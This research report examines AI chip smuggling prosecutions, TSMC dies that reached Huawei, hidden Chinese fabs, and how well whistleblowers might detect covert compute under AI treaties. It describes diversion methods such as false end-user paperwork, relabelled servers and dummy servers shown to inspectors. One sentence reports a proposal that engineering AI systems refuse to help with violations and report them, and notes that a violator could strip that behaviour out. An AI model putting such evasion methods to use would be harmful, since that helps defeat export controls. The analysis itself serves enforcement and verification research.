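Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. A company that sends an H100 from Singapore to Malaysia or China without an American licence may face serious penalties in the United States, but it has not broken Singapore law by doing so. Lying to get the chip, however, is a crime in Singapore. Section 424B of the penal code punishes fraud by false representation with up to 20 years in prison, far more than the maximum sentence for smuggling in most countries.

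Shanmugam first said the victims might be Singapore's own agencies, because customs documents might have misstated where the servers were going. Prosecutors instead named the suppliers as the victims in the charges, on the theory that Dell or Supermicro would not have sold the servers if it had known the truth about the buyer. They therefore have to prove that the buyer lied about who would use the servers, but not that any chips reached China. An onward shipment to someone else in Malaysia could be enough.

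This also makes the offence easier for an insider to recognise. An accounts clerk at Aperia would only need to see that the company had broken a promise to a supplier, and would not need to know which Nvidia chips require a licence, or for which countries.

The case has grown slowly since then. Police charged Lim in April 2026 and four companies in July, the first companies to face charges in the investigation. Police also seized about S$1 million from bank accounts and barred the sale of a house worth about S$55 million. Wei allegedly put about S$38 million of criminal proceeds into the house.

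On 13 November they charged a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, with 41 counts of money laundering, one for each time his two companies bought servers from an Aperia company. The companies bought 917 servers in total, for more than $100 million according to Fakti.bg's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore*. Shi's lawyer said his client was cooperating. Shi is due back in court on 4 January 2027. Wei's lawyer has called the charges against Wei mistaken, according to Infobae's *Singapur acusa a un quinto implicado en el caso de los servidores* (2026).

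21 months passed between the raids and the latest charges, and no court has yet given a verdict. Singapore also hasn't publicly established where the servers ended up, a problem Shanmugam had warned about at the start. His police could see what happened in Singapore but had to ask the United States and Malaysia about the rest.

### The American prosecutions

ALX Solutions was a small California company founded soon after the US first restricted AI chip exports in October 2022. Prosecutors charged two people with using it to send H100s and other Nvidia chips to China. According to the criminal complaint, ALX made at least 20 shipments to freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia, while it received its payments from companies in Hong Kong and China. A US export control officer tried to check on the Singapore customer named in one 2023 order, worth about $28 million, and could not find the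 company at its address. This visit is the closest thing to a first lead in the case, but it is unclear why the officer made it.

The Florida defendants allegedly worked through a company called Janford Realtor, which never dealt in property. They got 400 A100 chips to China, but law enforcement stopped two later shipments of more powerful chips. Prosecutors have not said how agents learned of those two shipments before they left. The source could have been, for example, an informant, an intercepted message or a supplier who became suspicious when a property firm tried to buy supercomputers.

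The Justice Department called its Texas-based investigation Operation Gatekeeper. Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, admitted shipping or trying to ship at least $160 million of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025, using more than $50 million that came from China. Prosecutors allege that workers in American warehouses replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company, Sandkyan. Several people must have handled the labels, and any of them could have asked why they were being changed, though temporary workers paid by the hour might not have cared.

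In the largest American case, prosecutors in New York charged a co-founder of Supermicro and two other men in March 2026 with diverting servers through a South-East Asian company, which press reports have identified as OBON. That company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. The Straits Times' *Man charged by US with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China* reports that the co-founder pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors have not accused Supermicro itself.

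The group allegedly filled a warehouse with dummy servers when inspectors were due. The engineers on the Caribbean Princess fooled their monitoring equipment in much the same way. An inspector who counts boxes and reads serial numbers can miss this, but the people who carried empty boxes into the warehouse would almost certainly have noticed. BIS eventually put a hold on shipments to the buyer, but the reason BIS became suspicious is not public.

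Greg Lui's arrest on 1 October 2026 revealed an alleged smuggling operation that had ended two years earlier. Lui owned EarthMade Computer, a reseller near Los Angeles. Prosecutors say that in 2023 and 2024 he and others bought servers from American manufacturers, gave the manufacturers false paperwork about the destination, and shipped the servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. He is charged with conspiring to break export laws, smuggling, and conspiring to launder money.

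*Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) reports that, according to the indictment, EarthMade received more than $176 million from two shipping companies in Malaysia between January and October 2024. A seller normally pays shipping companies to move its goods, so payments in the other direction should have looked odd to anyone who saw EarthMade's accounts, even a bookkeeper or a bank that knew nothing about chips.

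Reports from banks may well have started some of these cases. American banks must report suspicious payments to the Treasury, and the law forbids them to reveal that they have done so. A bank's report could therefore have led to any of the American indictments without being mentioned in court. In the US Department of Justice's announcement of Lui's arrest, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026), an FBI official thanked partners across the government and the private sector for their help. He may have meant a bank or a server maker, or the thanks may have been a formality.

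The filings are more informative about the evidence investigators used once they were suspicious. Investigators relied heavily on export records, bank transfers, invoices and the defendants' messages, all of which exist whether or not an employee talks. A whistleblower could still have told them which of thousands of small exporters to look at.

### Taiwan: employees among the accused

In most proposals for whistleblower rewards, the ideal informant is someone at a chip maker or server builder who handles sales and customer checks. Prosecutors in Taiwan allege that such people organised smuggling there. On 24 August 2026 they charged nine people, including a senior Nvidia manager and two Supermicro employees, with offences connected to sending servers to China. Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) counts eight. The Business Times' *Taiwan indicts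 Nvidia manager after chip smuggling probe* describes the case as Taiwan's first known crackdown on the black market in AI chips.

Seventy-four servers with B300 chips, among Nvidia's most advanced, reached China. Of these, 50 went through Indonesia, 8 through Japan and Hong Kong, and 16 directly. The authorities seized another 56 at the border. Some of the defendants had set up a company in Japan, and some had allegedly created fake websites to make buyers look real.

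According to a prosecutors' document cited in AP's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026), staff had to visit any customer that bought more than eight of these servers. The number that went through Japan was also eight. This may be a coincidence, and those eight may not have been a single order, but people who worked for the companies would have known the limit. Prosecutors described the Nvidia manager as the key figure who authorised the release of the chips. If they are right, the check failed because the group included people who were supposed to carry it out.

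Nvidia said that it would work with the authorities to resolve the allegations. Taiwan has not accused it or Supermicro of wrongdoing.

The first lead in this case is also unknown. Supermicro said that the arrests of two of its former employees resulted from its cooperation with the authorities. This could mean that the company found the problem and reported it, which would make an employer the source, but it could equally mean that it handed over files when investigators asked. Customs officers may have found the 56 servers themselves, or they may have known in advance what to look for.

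Breaking American export controls is not a crime in Taiwan, so prosecutors there used other laws, as they did in Singapore. CNA's *Nvidia worker among 9 charged in Taiwan chip smuggling case* reports charges of breach of trust and forgery against eight of the nine, and of embezzlement against three. A breach of trust charge treats the employer as a victim of its own staff, which gives the company a good reason to help prosecutors. Supermicro's conduct in Taiwan fits this, and contrasts sharply with Singapore's account of the company.

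Two of the Taiwanese defendants confessed and cooperated, and prosecutors asked the court to treat them more leniently. Leniency is a reward for information, and in a conspiracy of nine people it may be a stronger incentive than cash. But it works best once the police have made the first arrests and each suspect worries that another will talk.

The group seems to have been short-lived, since Nvidia only announced the B300 in March 2025 and Taiwanese prosecutors had suspects in custody by the summer of 2026. Most of the American schemes in the table ran longer or took longer to reach court.

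### Megaspeed: suspicion without a decision

US officials were suspicious of Megaspeed by 2024 but did not restrict its purchases until 23 November 2026. In between, the Singapore cloud company became the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in South-East Asia. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist* cites Bloomberg's figure of at least $4.6 billion for the Nvidia hardware that Megaspeed imported through affiliates between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Megaspeed denies diverting chips and says it follows the law. Neither US nor Singaporean prosecutors have charged it yet.

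Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) summarises a joint statement that the Commerce and Justice Departments issued on 16 November. According to the statement, Commerce opened its investigation into Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on an internal "no sell" list. The Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation. The statement did not explain what the suspicious activity was or who had noticed it.

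Singapore was also investigating Megaspeed, one of the companies in an investigation that its police and customs had opened in February 2025. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs says it first learned of the American interest on 24 June, when BIS inspected Megaspeed's premises with the company's consent. By then the American inquiry was at least six months old. Singapore's police questioned a Megaspeed executive the same day as the inspection and took her passport.

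The police wanted to know whether servers that had passed through Singapore to Malaysia had gone on to another country. They needed records from Supermicro, which had supplied the servers and, they say, gave only limited cooperation. In July 2025 they asked American officials for help, and they repeated the request several times from September onwards. By November 2026 they had received little in response. In February 2026 the police concluded that they did not have enough evidence that the executive had committed an offence over the declarations, but found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information about her role. They issued a warning and barred her from returning.

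Megaspeed has said Singapore's inquiry ended without action against it, but the ministry says investigations into the company and six people continue. None of the six has been in Singapore since the inquiry began.

In Washington, the inquiry reportedly met obstacles inside BIS. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia intervened in US probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling* reports, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that Nvidia's general counsel called Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, in late summer 2025 to ask whether BIS had played a part in the executive's detention in Singapore. The same people said that in the following weeks, BIS staff had to send every request to Nvidia through Kessler or get his approval first, a rule that applied to no other company. The staff also could not mention Megaspeed or its Malaysian subsidiary in messages to outsiders.

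Nobody has shown that Nvidia asked for these limits. When staff forwarded Kessler an email from Nvidia's lawyer, he told them to keep handling the case by the book. BIS says it conducts all enforcement that way and that enforcement is at an all-time high. Nvidia says it talks to officials to answer their questions and pass on what it has learned. The joint statement complained of inaccurate reporting about the case but did not identify the reports.

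In late 2025 the Justice Department asked BIS to pause its own work. This could be routine, since prosecutors often don't want a civil case to reveal their evidence or alert witnesses. The unnamed sources were more critical, saying that BIS had made no progress since then even though it had enough evidence to proceed. It is unclear from the available facts which explanation is right, and an informant waiting for a reply couldn't tell either.

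A whistleblower who contacted BIS about Megaspeed that autumn would have reached staff who reportedly could not name the company when writing to outside witnesses. The proposed reward programme would not have changed that, but the bill's 60-day deadline for judging a report might have forced somebody to record a decision.

Physical checks were also largely inconclusive. Nvidia visited 12 data centres that Megaspeed used in three countries and told Bloomberg in November 2025 that everything was where it should be. Bloomberg then compared Nvidia's count with trade records and found that the count was about 50,000 chips short. Nvidia replied that it had since found the missing hardware in other warehouses, but would not give a number. Two of the eight data-centre operators on Nvidia's list said they did not have Megaspeed's equipment. *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026)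 reports that US officials have pointed to gaps in Nvidia's checks for smuggling more generally.

The journalists who found this shortfall had no power to demand an explanation, whereas the UN inspectors in Iraq did. A technician at either operator could help resolve the dispute.

Accounts of when Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed also conflict. American officials date the "no sell" decision to June 2025. Malaysian trade records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 processors, worth about $787 million, in November 2025, though these could have come from earlier orders or through other companies. According to one unnamed source, Nvidia's general counsel told a White House official in about August 2026 that the company had stopped because of bad publicity. That publicity began only in October 2025, four months after the officials' date.

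Raj notes in *Explained* that Commerce did not restrict Megaspeed when Nvidia put it on the list in June 2025. Commerce did so 17 months later, and experts disagree about how much the restriction does. BIS put Megaspeed and six related firms on the Entity List without the Footnote 4 designation, which would have extended the ban to more goods made abroad with American technology. Chris McGuire, who worked on export controls in the Biden administration, argues that the restriction therefore barely affects Megaspeed's access to Nvidia chips, because TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan.

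Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* argues that a separate rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made, and that BIS will now normally refuse Megaspeed a licence. These controls seem to cover the best chips, but weaker ones may still reach the company.

The Singapore fraud case may also be connected to Megaspeed. PTI's *Chinese National Charged In Singapore Played Key Role In Megaspeed* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Li Ming, one of the first three defendants, took part in major decisions at the company. The Journal relied on people familiar with the business, and the charges against Li do not name Megaspeed. The Journal also reported that some Megaspeed servers were illegally moved from Malaysia to a company in Shanghai. If the report is accurate, an anonymous tip in early 2025 led police to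 a man near the centre of the region's biggest suspected diversion. Police had Megaspeed on their list by that February, but they have not said whether that was because of the tip.

### How much of the smuggling these cases cover

According to the joint American statement, 17 people had been charged in six investigations, over chips worth billions of dollars. Two serious public estimates cover the total number of chips smuggled. CNAS estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Epoch AI estimated that the total through 2025 was equivalent to 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s, with a central figure of 660,000, though this depends on an assumed detection rate.

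Epoch AI measures chips by computing power, so one B300 counts as more than two H100s, and the number of physical chips is lower than its estimate. Neither estimate covers chips that TSMC made for Huawei.

Most of the prosecutions look small next to these totals. In one order, Lui allegedly paid about $7.6 million for 27 servers with H100s. If each server held the usual eight chips, the price was about $35,000 per chip. At that price, the goods in the Singapore, Lui and Gatekeeper cases, together worth about $850 million, would amount to about 24,000 H100s, or about 8% of Epoch AI's lowest figure and 4% of its central one.

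Even 24,000 is probably too high. Agents seized some of the Gatekeeper chips before they left, and Singapore has not shown that the servers in its case reached China. The 917 servers that Shi's companies bought cost roughly $110,000 each, much less than Lui paid for a server with H100s, so many of them may have held cheaper chips.

Epoch AI's count of missing chips depends mostly on the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases. If Megaspeed can account for its machines, the count will fall sharply, and the estimate of the total should fall too. New cases will push both up. Lui allegedly sold his last servers in 2024 and the public heard of him in October 2026, so a smuggler who was equally careful in 2025 might not appear in court until late 2027.

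## Hidden chip production: Huawei's chips from TSMC and undisclosed fabs in China

Buyers barred by export controls can also get chips by having a legitimate factory make them under someone else's name, which estimates of chip smuggling leave out. TSMC made at least two million dies, the bare chips cut from a silicon wafer, that reached Huawei after US rules cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020. A Canadian laboratory exposed this by taking apart a Huawei processor. There is no public evidence that anyone at the companies involved reported it.

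### From order to discovery

The dies went into the Ascend 910B, a Huawei AI processor. TSMC had openly made its predecessor, the Ascend 910, but says it has not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020, according to Focus Taiwan. Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer not then on the US blacklist, later ordered dies from TSMC that matched the 910B's. Sophgo has denied doing any business with Huawei, directly or through others.

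The date of Sophgo's first order is not public. Production probably began by early 2024, because wafers of this kind take roughly three months to fabricate and Huawei was selling the finished processors in large numbers that year.

In the autumn of 2024 TechInsights, an Ottawa firm that analyses chips, found a TSMC die inside a Huawei 910B. TSMC learned of the finding, stopped shipping to Sophgo and alerted the US government in about the second week of October. On 18 October TSMC responded to a press report that the Commerce Department was investigating it over chips for Huawei. It said it would act promptly if it had any reason to suspect a problem (Taipei Times, 2024), though it had apparently already alerted the government by then. *The Biden Administration's Export Controls at Two* (Ang, 2024) reports that TSMC suspended shipments to at least two clients, so Sophgo may not have been the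 only suspect.

TSMC told US and Taiwanese authorities in October 2024 that a customer's chip might have reached a restricted entity, according to its annual report, quoted in Wccftech's *TSMC Confirms It Notified US About Shipping Chip To Banned Company* (2025). Focus Taiwan dates this notice to 2023, which would mean TSMC knew a year earlier, but the company's own date is more reliable.

Estimates of the number of dies differ. Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025) gives a figure of nearly three million. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*, government officials told the think tank CSIS that there were more than two million and that Huawei had all of them.

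### How a teardown identifies the maker

To find out who made a chip, a laboratory opens the package, strips the die layer by layer and photographs it under an electron microscope. The dimensions of the transistors, wiring layers and memory cells differ between manufacturers, even when they all call their process "7 nanometre". TechInsights' *Featured Report Analysis*, from July 2024, covers these features in the older Ascend 910 and names the TSMC process used to make it. The firm therefore had a TSMC-made Huawei die for comparison when it examined the 910B. It sells its detailed results to subscribers, so most outsiders cannot check them, but TSMC's response supports the identification.

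Analysts had credited the 910B to SMIC, China's largest contract chip maker. Photographs of the die had circulated as pictures of an SMIC product, and Tom's Hardware noted that the die had fewer computing cores than the TSMC-made original. This mistake helped Huawei, which could sell the processors openly while people believed they came from a Chinese factory.

The teardown did not show when TSMC had made the die or for whom. *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC* (Tom's Hardware) gives two innocent explanations, that Huawei was using up dies from before the 2020 restrictions or that the US government had granted TSMC a licence. It casts doubt on whether old stock could cover sales of more than half a million processors in 2024. Only TSMC's records could identify the customer. TSMC followed up the laboratory's lead by comparing the die with its customers' design files,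 which led to Sophgo.

Teardowns also require someone outside to get hold of a finished chip, which is easy with a commercial product but much harder if every chip goes to a guarded military site. Even in this case, the discovery came after TSMC had delivered the dies.

### Who could have known

TSMC's engineers needed the chip's complete layout to manufacture it, so they could see that the die was very large and full of repeated computing cores. A wafer holds only several dozen working dies of that size, so an order of nearly three million would have taken tens of thousands of wafers. Anyone who had also worked on the Ascend 910 might have noticed a resemblance, though the two designs differ and different people may have handled them.

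In its annual report for 2025, TSMC argues that it sees little of what happens to a chip after delivery, and that foundries may be unable to check a chip's performance independently. TSMC is under investigation, so it has an interest in making this argument. Even so, to recognise an offence, an engineer would have had to recognise an AI chip and also doubt that Sophgo was the real customer. The account managers were better placed to question who the customer was, because they could ask what products Sophgo sold and who was buying so many of them.

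Outside TSMC, more people probably knew the truth. If Sophgo was a front, its managers knew where the design came from, its finance staff could see who paid, and its shipping staff knew where the dies went. Huawei's designers and packaging engineers would have known that the dies came from TSMC. SMIC's managers would have known that their factory had not made all the chips the press credited to it.

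None of these people is publicly known to have alerted an authority or a journalist before the teardown. A secret tip remains possible, because it is unclear whether the Commerce Department began asking questions before or after TSMC contacted it. If the department asked first, it could have heard from TechInsights, an intelligence agency or an employee.

The silence of TSMC's staff is the most instructive. Those in Taiwan did not face Chinese secrecy law, and an early report might have earned one of them more than $100 million under the reward scheme now before Congress. No such scheme for export violations existed at the time, but a reward would have helped only if someone had realised the chips were for Huawei. The most likely explanation for the silence is that most of the engineers believed the customer.

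### Two years without a penalty

Reuters reported in April 2025, in an article carried by Claims Journal, that TSMC could face a fine of $1 billion or more. The fine is limited to twice the transaction value, so a $1 billion fine would require sales of at least $500 million, or about $170 a die if TSMC sold three million dies. As of early December 2026, neither the Commerce Department nor TSMC appears to have announced a settlement. TSMC's annual report for 2025 lists a patent dispute as its only material legal proceeding, but an investigation that has not led to charges might not be listed there.

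Officials moved faster against the customer, Sophgo, which they blacklisted in January 2025, according to Verdict. That month they also issued the Foundry Rule to address the loophole. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* describes the rule as a white list for producing advanced chips. CSIS expected it to stop Chinese AI companies from using TSMC, even through complicated chains of shell companies.

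The November 2026 rule goes further. A foundry must now presume that a logic chip is a controlled AI chip if it uses a 16/14-nanometre or finer process and has enough transistors, unless an approved designer vouches for it. The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) explains that most designers with a Chinese parent company can no longer rebut this presumption. TSMC reportedly responded by holding back shipments to Chinese and other designers. One industry source complained that the rule also covers chips for phones and cars.

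Al Bayan's *واشنطن تشدد الخناق على الرقائق الصينية* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that TSMC has also begun to look more closely at customers' owners, main shareholders, packaging firms and shipping routes, including for orders placed through intermediaries outside China. These checks should help TSMC's staff spot false customers, which previously depended on an engineer becoming suspicious without being asked to look.

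### Fabs and machines with hidden backers

A company can also hide production by putting a fab in another firm's name or by developing the fab's machines in secret. Several such cases in China have become public, but insiders clearly helped expose only two of them.

| Activity | Source | What the source established |
|---|---|---|
| SMIC's 7-nanometre phone chips, 2023 | Teardown | The maker and the process |
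| Fabs said to belong to a Huawei network, 2023 | Trade association, evidence unpublished | The alleged backer and a rough number of sites |
| Three sites in Shenzhen, 2025 | Satellite images and unnamed people | Location, size and alleged links to Huawei |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography prototype, 2025 | Unnamed people, patents and auction listings | That the machine existed and how far it had got |
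| Unlicensed supplies to SMIC's fabs, 2021–22 | The supplier's own disclosure | Which goods went in |

SMIC's fabs were publicly known, but what they could make was secret. In September 2023, Huawei's new Mate 60 Pro phone was found to contain a 7-nanometre SMIC processor, well beyond the limit that US controls were meant to impose. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* explains that SMIC made the chip on older lithography machines by splitting each fine pattern into several coarser ones and exposing the wafer repeatedly. Many engineers must have worked on this for years, but outsiders confirmed it by opening a phone that anyone in China could buy.

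The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, warned in August 2023 of a network of fabs whose ownership was hidden. According to Bloomberg, it said that Huawei had acquired at least two existing plants and was building at least three more under other companies' names, with about $30 billion in state support. Because Huawei was on the US Entity List, a fab that appeared to belong to another company could buy American equipment that Huawei could not.

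The association did not publish its evidence. Some of its members sell to Chinese customers, so the warning may have come from salespeople and service engineers who had worked out who those customers really were. In that case it would be a kind of insider report, with the trade body protecting the individuals by passing it on. It could equally have come from corporate registries and market gossip. The association's members also had a commercial interest in how Washington treated Chinese competitors, which is a good reason to want the evidence but not to dismiss the claim.

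In December 2024 the US government added 140 Chinese companies to the Entity List. According to The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024), these included suppliers and shell companies that might pass goods to Huawei and SMIC. It is not publicly known whether the 2023 warning contributed to any of the listings.

The Financial Times published satellite images in May 2025 of three large chip sites in the Guanlan area of Shenzhen. The images could show when construction started and how big the buildings were, but the newspaper needed people with knowledge of the sites to learn that Huawei ran one and was connected with the others.

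Equipment suppliers could fill the same gap, since they deliver, install and repair the machines. Exyte, a German company that builds fabs, voluntarily told US officials that its Shanghai affiliate had arranged 13 unlicensed transfers to SMIC, covering 884 items such as flowmeters and pressure gauges. Mondaq's *BIS Fines Exyte $1.5 Million For Unlicensed Transfers To China's SMIC* (2026) explains that staff knew the goods were for SMIC but did not realise that moving them within China could require a licence. However, SMIC was on the Entity List under its own name. If an unknown firm had owned the fab on paper, Exyte might never have found a violation to disclose.

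Suppliers don't always want to find a problem. Applied Materials, an American maker of chip equipment, paid $252 million in February 2026 over 56 actual or attempted shipments to SMIC through its South Korean subsidiary. According to Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update*, staff worried in internal messages about delays, licence refusals and losing SMIC's business to competitors. The company apparently thought that finishing the machines in Korea exempted them from US rules. Many employees must have known where the machines were going, but if they accepted that argument, they would have seen nothing to report.

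### The lithography prototype

The most secretive of the five projects became known because people talked about it. In December 2025, Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype of an extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, a type that only ASML sells and that no customer in China has ever been able to buy. Daily Sabah's *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) carries the full report.

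A team of former ASML engineers finished the prototype in early 2025. It filled almost an entire factory floor and could generate the required light, but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. The main weakness was the optics, because the team could not get mirrors like those the German firm Zeiss makes for ASML.

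Two people with knowledge of the project gave Reuters most of this, and others confirmed parts of it. Reuters does not describe their jobs, so they may have been employees, relatives, contractors or officials. Their motives are also unclear. One of them said China wanted the United States "100% kicked out" of its supply chains, which could be a warning or a boast. A government might welcome such a leak if it made foreign export controls look futile.

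Public records supported the account. A former head of light-source technology at ASML, now at a Shanghai institute, led a team that had filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. Online auctions in China had sold older ASML equipment as recently as October 2025, consistent with the sources' claim that the project salvaged parts from used machines. A former ASML engineer told Reuters that the project was technically feasible. This evidence doesn't prove that the prototype works, but the account has much more support than Curveball's did.

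Rotblat's idea of watching where specialists go would have worked quite well here, because the project relied on recently retired, Chinese-born ASML engineers, whose former colleagues could have noticed their disappearance. But ASML said it could not control where former staff worked, and European privacy law limits its ability to track them. Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025) quotes an observer who called the affair a "massive security failure" by the Dutch authorities.

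### Why insiders in China might stay silent

Engineers on these projects have little reason to report them, because the work doesn't violate Chinese law. China's government pays for the EUV project and does not recognise US limits on what Huawei may buy. An engineer may well be proud of the work. One with doubts would have to report them to a foreign government, and Chinese law treats people who do that much as German courts treated informers in the 1920s.

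China's criminal code sets a normal sentence of five to ten years in prison for giving state secrets or intelligence to foreign organisations, and allows life imprisonment or death in the most serious cases. The amended Counter-Espionage Law, in force since July 2023, covers documents and data that affect national security even if they are unclassified. The state-secrets law restricts foreign travel for people in secret work, and for a period after they leave that work. This makes it difficult to flee first and talk afterwards, as both Iraqi defectors did.

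It is also risky for informants in China to supply the kind of photographs and documents that made the strongest informants elsewhere believable. The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids people to give data stored in China to foreign law-enforcement agencies without official approval. An accountant who sent BIS a Huawei invoice could break this law even if the invoice contained no state secret.

China also runs a reward programme. Since June 2022 the Ministry of State Security has had national rules for paying people who report threats to national security, with more than 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) for the most valuable tips. That is much less than the signing bonuses of 3 million to 5 million yuan that China offered chip specialists abroad, and it is unlikely to turn many engineers into informers. But it could still deter a would-be whistleblower who fears that even one colleague might take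 the money.

The projects are also organised so that few people know much about them. Recruits to the EUV laboratory received identity cards in false names and had to use those names at work. About 100 recent graduates took lithography components apart and reassembled them, each at a desk filmed by its own camera. Huawei kept its chip teams separate, had many of their members sleep on site during the week and restricted phone access for the most sensitive work.

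These measures were not fully effective. On arrival, one veteran engineer immediately recognised former ASML colleagues who were using new names, because China had hired them for the same rare expertise. At least two people described the project to foreign journalists despite the risk. They may have chosen Reuters over a government because talking to a reporter leaves less evidence, requires no claim form and feels less like spying, although the law may not make that distinction.

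Some witnesses are easier to reach. Two Chinese nationals working for ASML in the Netherlands told Reuters that Huawei's recruiters had been approaching them since at least 2020. They could report this without entering a secret laboratory or breaking their employer's trust, though having relatives in China might still make them cautious. Foreign investigators can also reach dealers in second-hand equipment and the banks that auction it. These witnesses can reveal that a project is hiring and buying, but usually not how well it is going.

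### Finding a fab and knowing its output

The number of AI chips a fab makes depends on how many wafers it processes, what share of them carry AI chips, how many dies fit on each wafer and what fraction of the dies work (the yield). Satellite images help estimate only the number of wafers.

Suppose a hypothetical fab processes 10,000 wafers a month, with room for 80 large dies on each. If all the wafers carry AI chips and the yield is 60%, the fab makes 480,000 good AI dies a month. If half the wafers carry phone chips and the yield is 20%, it makes 80,000. The building looks the same from above in both cases. A test engineer would know the yield and a production planner would know the mix of products, but in a company that restricts information between teams, one employee may not know both.

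Huawei's stock of TSMC dies makes it even harder to judge Chinese fabs by their products. Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that TechInsights found TSMC dies in several samples of the newer Ascend 910C a year after TSMC stopped the shipments. Particle.news' *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips*, summarising other outlets, reports that Huawei planned to use up to 1.6 million dies across its Ascend products in 2026. Three million stockpiled dies would cover almost two years at that rate, although Huawei had already used some of them. Huawei could therefore sell many processors while SMIC produced very few AI dies, in which case sales would greatly overstate Chinese production.

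More teardowns would help. If a laboratory opened 20 processors chosen at random and found TSMC dies in all of them, it could be 95% confident that fewer than about 14% of the processors contained Chinese-made dies. But in practice, samples are not random, because laboratories test whatever they can buy, and one batch may come from a single week's production.

Memory is a further constraint. The same 910C samples contained an older type of high-bandwidth memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, both of which say they stopped selling to Huawei after the 2020 controls. If Huawei runs out of memory before it runs out of dies, the number of dies overstates how many processors it can build. A warehouse manager with both stock lists could quickly tell which will run out first, which can't be determined from teardowns or satellite images.

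## Estimating the chance that covert compute is reported

Researchers who design AI treaties count on insiders to reveal what satellites and sales records miss, but they rarely estimate how likely that is. A rough estimate depends on how many people know, how often each of them reports, how often officials confirm a report, and how long the secret has to last. Illustrative values give a chance of about 3% for a small smuggling ring and 59% for a secret fab. The fab's figure drops to 9% if its staff report a tenth as often, and there is little evidence about which figure is closer to the truth.

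### What the proposals assume

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for controlling AI hardware and found whistleblower protections in five of them. Four include interviews or human intelligence, and two would monitor where AI researchers work. They conclude that when a state actively hides its chips, nobody can rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. They expect whistleblowers to help find such sites but don't estimate how much.

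In one of the earlier proposals, *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) listed whistleblowing among the methods that a country can use without the suspected state's permission. They recommended rewards, legal support, job protection and anonymous channels. They cited the SEC's programme as a precedent, though it mostly deals with companies that an American agency can investigate directly. They also recognised that a state could keep its project small or physically stop employees from contacting anyone. To counter this, they proposed regular in-person interviews with staff, but inspectors would need the state's permission to conduct them.

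*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes how such interviews might run. Employees would visit a building near their workplace that had been secured by the inspectors. All visits would last the same length of time, so that a long one did not give an informant away. Employees could read, on a screen hidden from both sides' minders, what their employer had declared about their work, and could tell the inspectors if it was false. The inspectors would use publications and other public traces to check that the employer had sent the right people.

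The same study claims that any one of its six layers of verification, including whistleblower programmes, could verify compliance on its own if states implemented it fully. This is hard to reconcile with its warning that a state might find enough loyal accomplices and isolate them. Its more promising idea is to approach specialists whom a violator would struggle to replace. For example, tampering with the security features of AI chips takes experts in hardware security. One academic estimated that the United States has 100 to 200 of them, including graduate students, and another counted at least 200 in Europe. Inspectors could plausibly get to know most of the leading experts.

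The study also suggests requiring AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A violator could remove that behaviour, but the people who removed it would become witnesses.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more optimistic and call whistleblower programmes and interviews "likely to be effective". To locate chips, however, they prefer tracking each one from the factory to trying to discover secret data centres. An insider would then mainly need to report that someone had tampered with the records or moved the chips, and such a claim is easier to confirm than a rumour about an unknown building.

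*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* calls for insiders to report banned research as well as hidden chips, but the treaty it proposes would rely mainly on member states' intelligence to find violations. Koopmanschap and Barten say the treaty would also monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s. A cluster of that size is two ordinary servers, which a couple of people could install in an afternoon.

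*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) recommends secure and anonymous channels for reporting secret AI projects, alongside interviews with researchers and people close to them. It also proposes sting operations, in which agents pretend to recruit for a covert project. Stings could catch willing recruits and also encourage reporting, because a researcher who gets a strange job offer can't tell whether it is genuine and is safest reporting it. Stings would do little about a government that assigns its own employees to the work.

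### The published numbers

The most specific published figure comes from *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, presents as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040 and have to find the world's existing AI chips. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the group estimates that the two countries could find 98.5% of these chips. Most are in enormous data centres that are hard to hide, and the countries would trace the rest through customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

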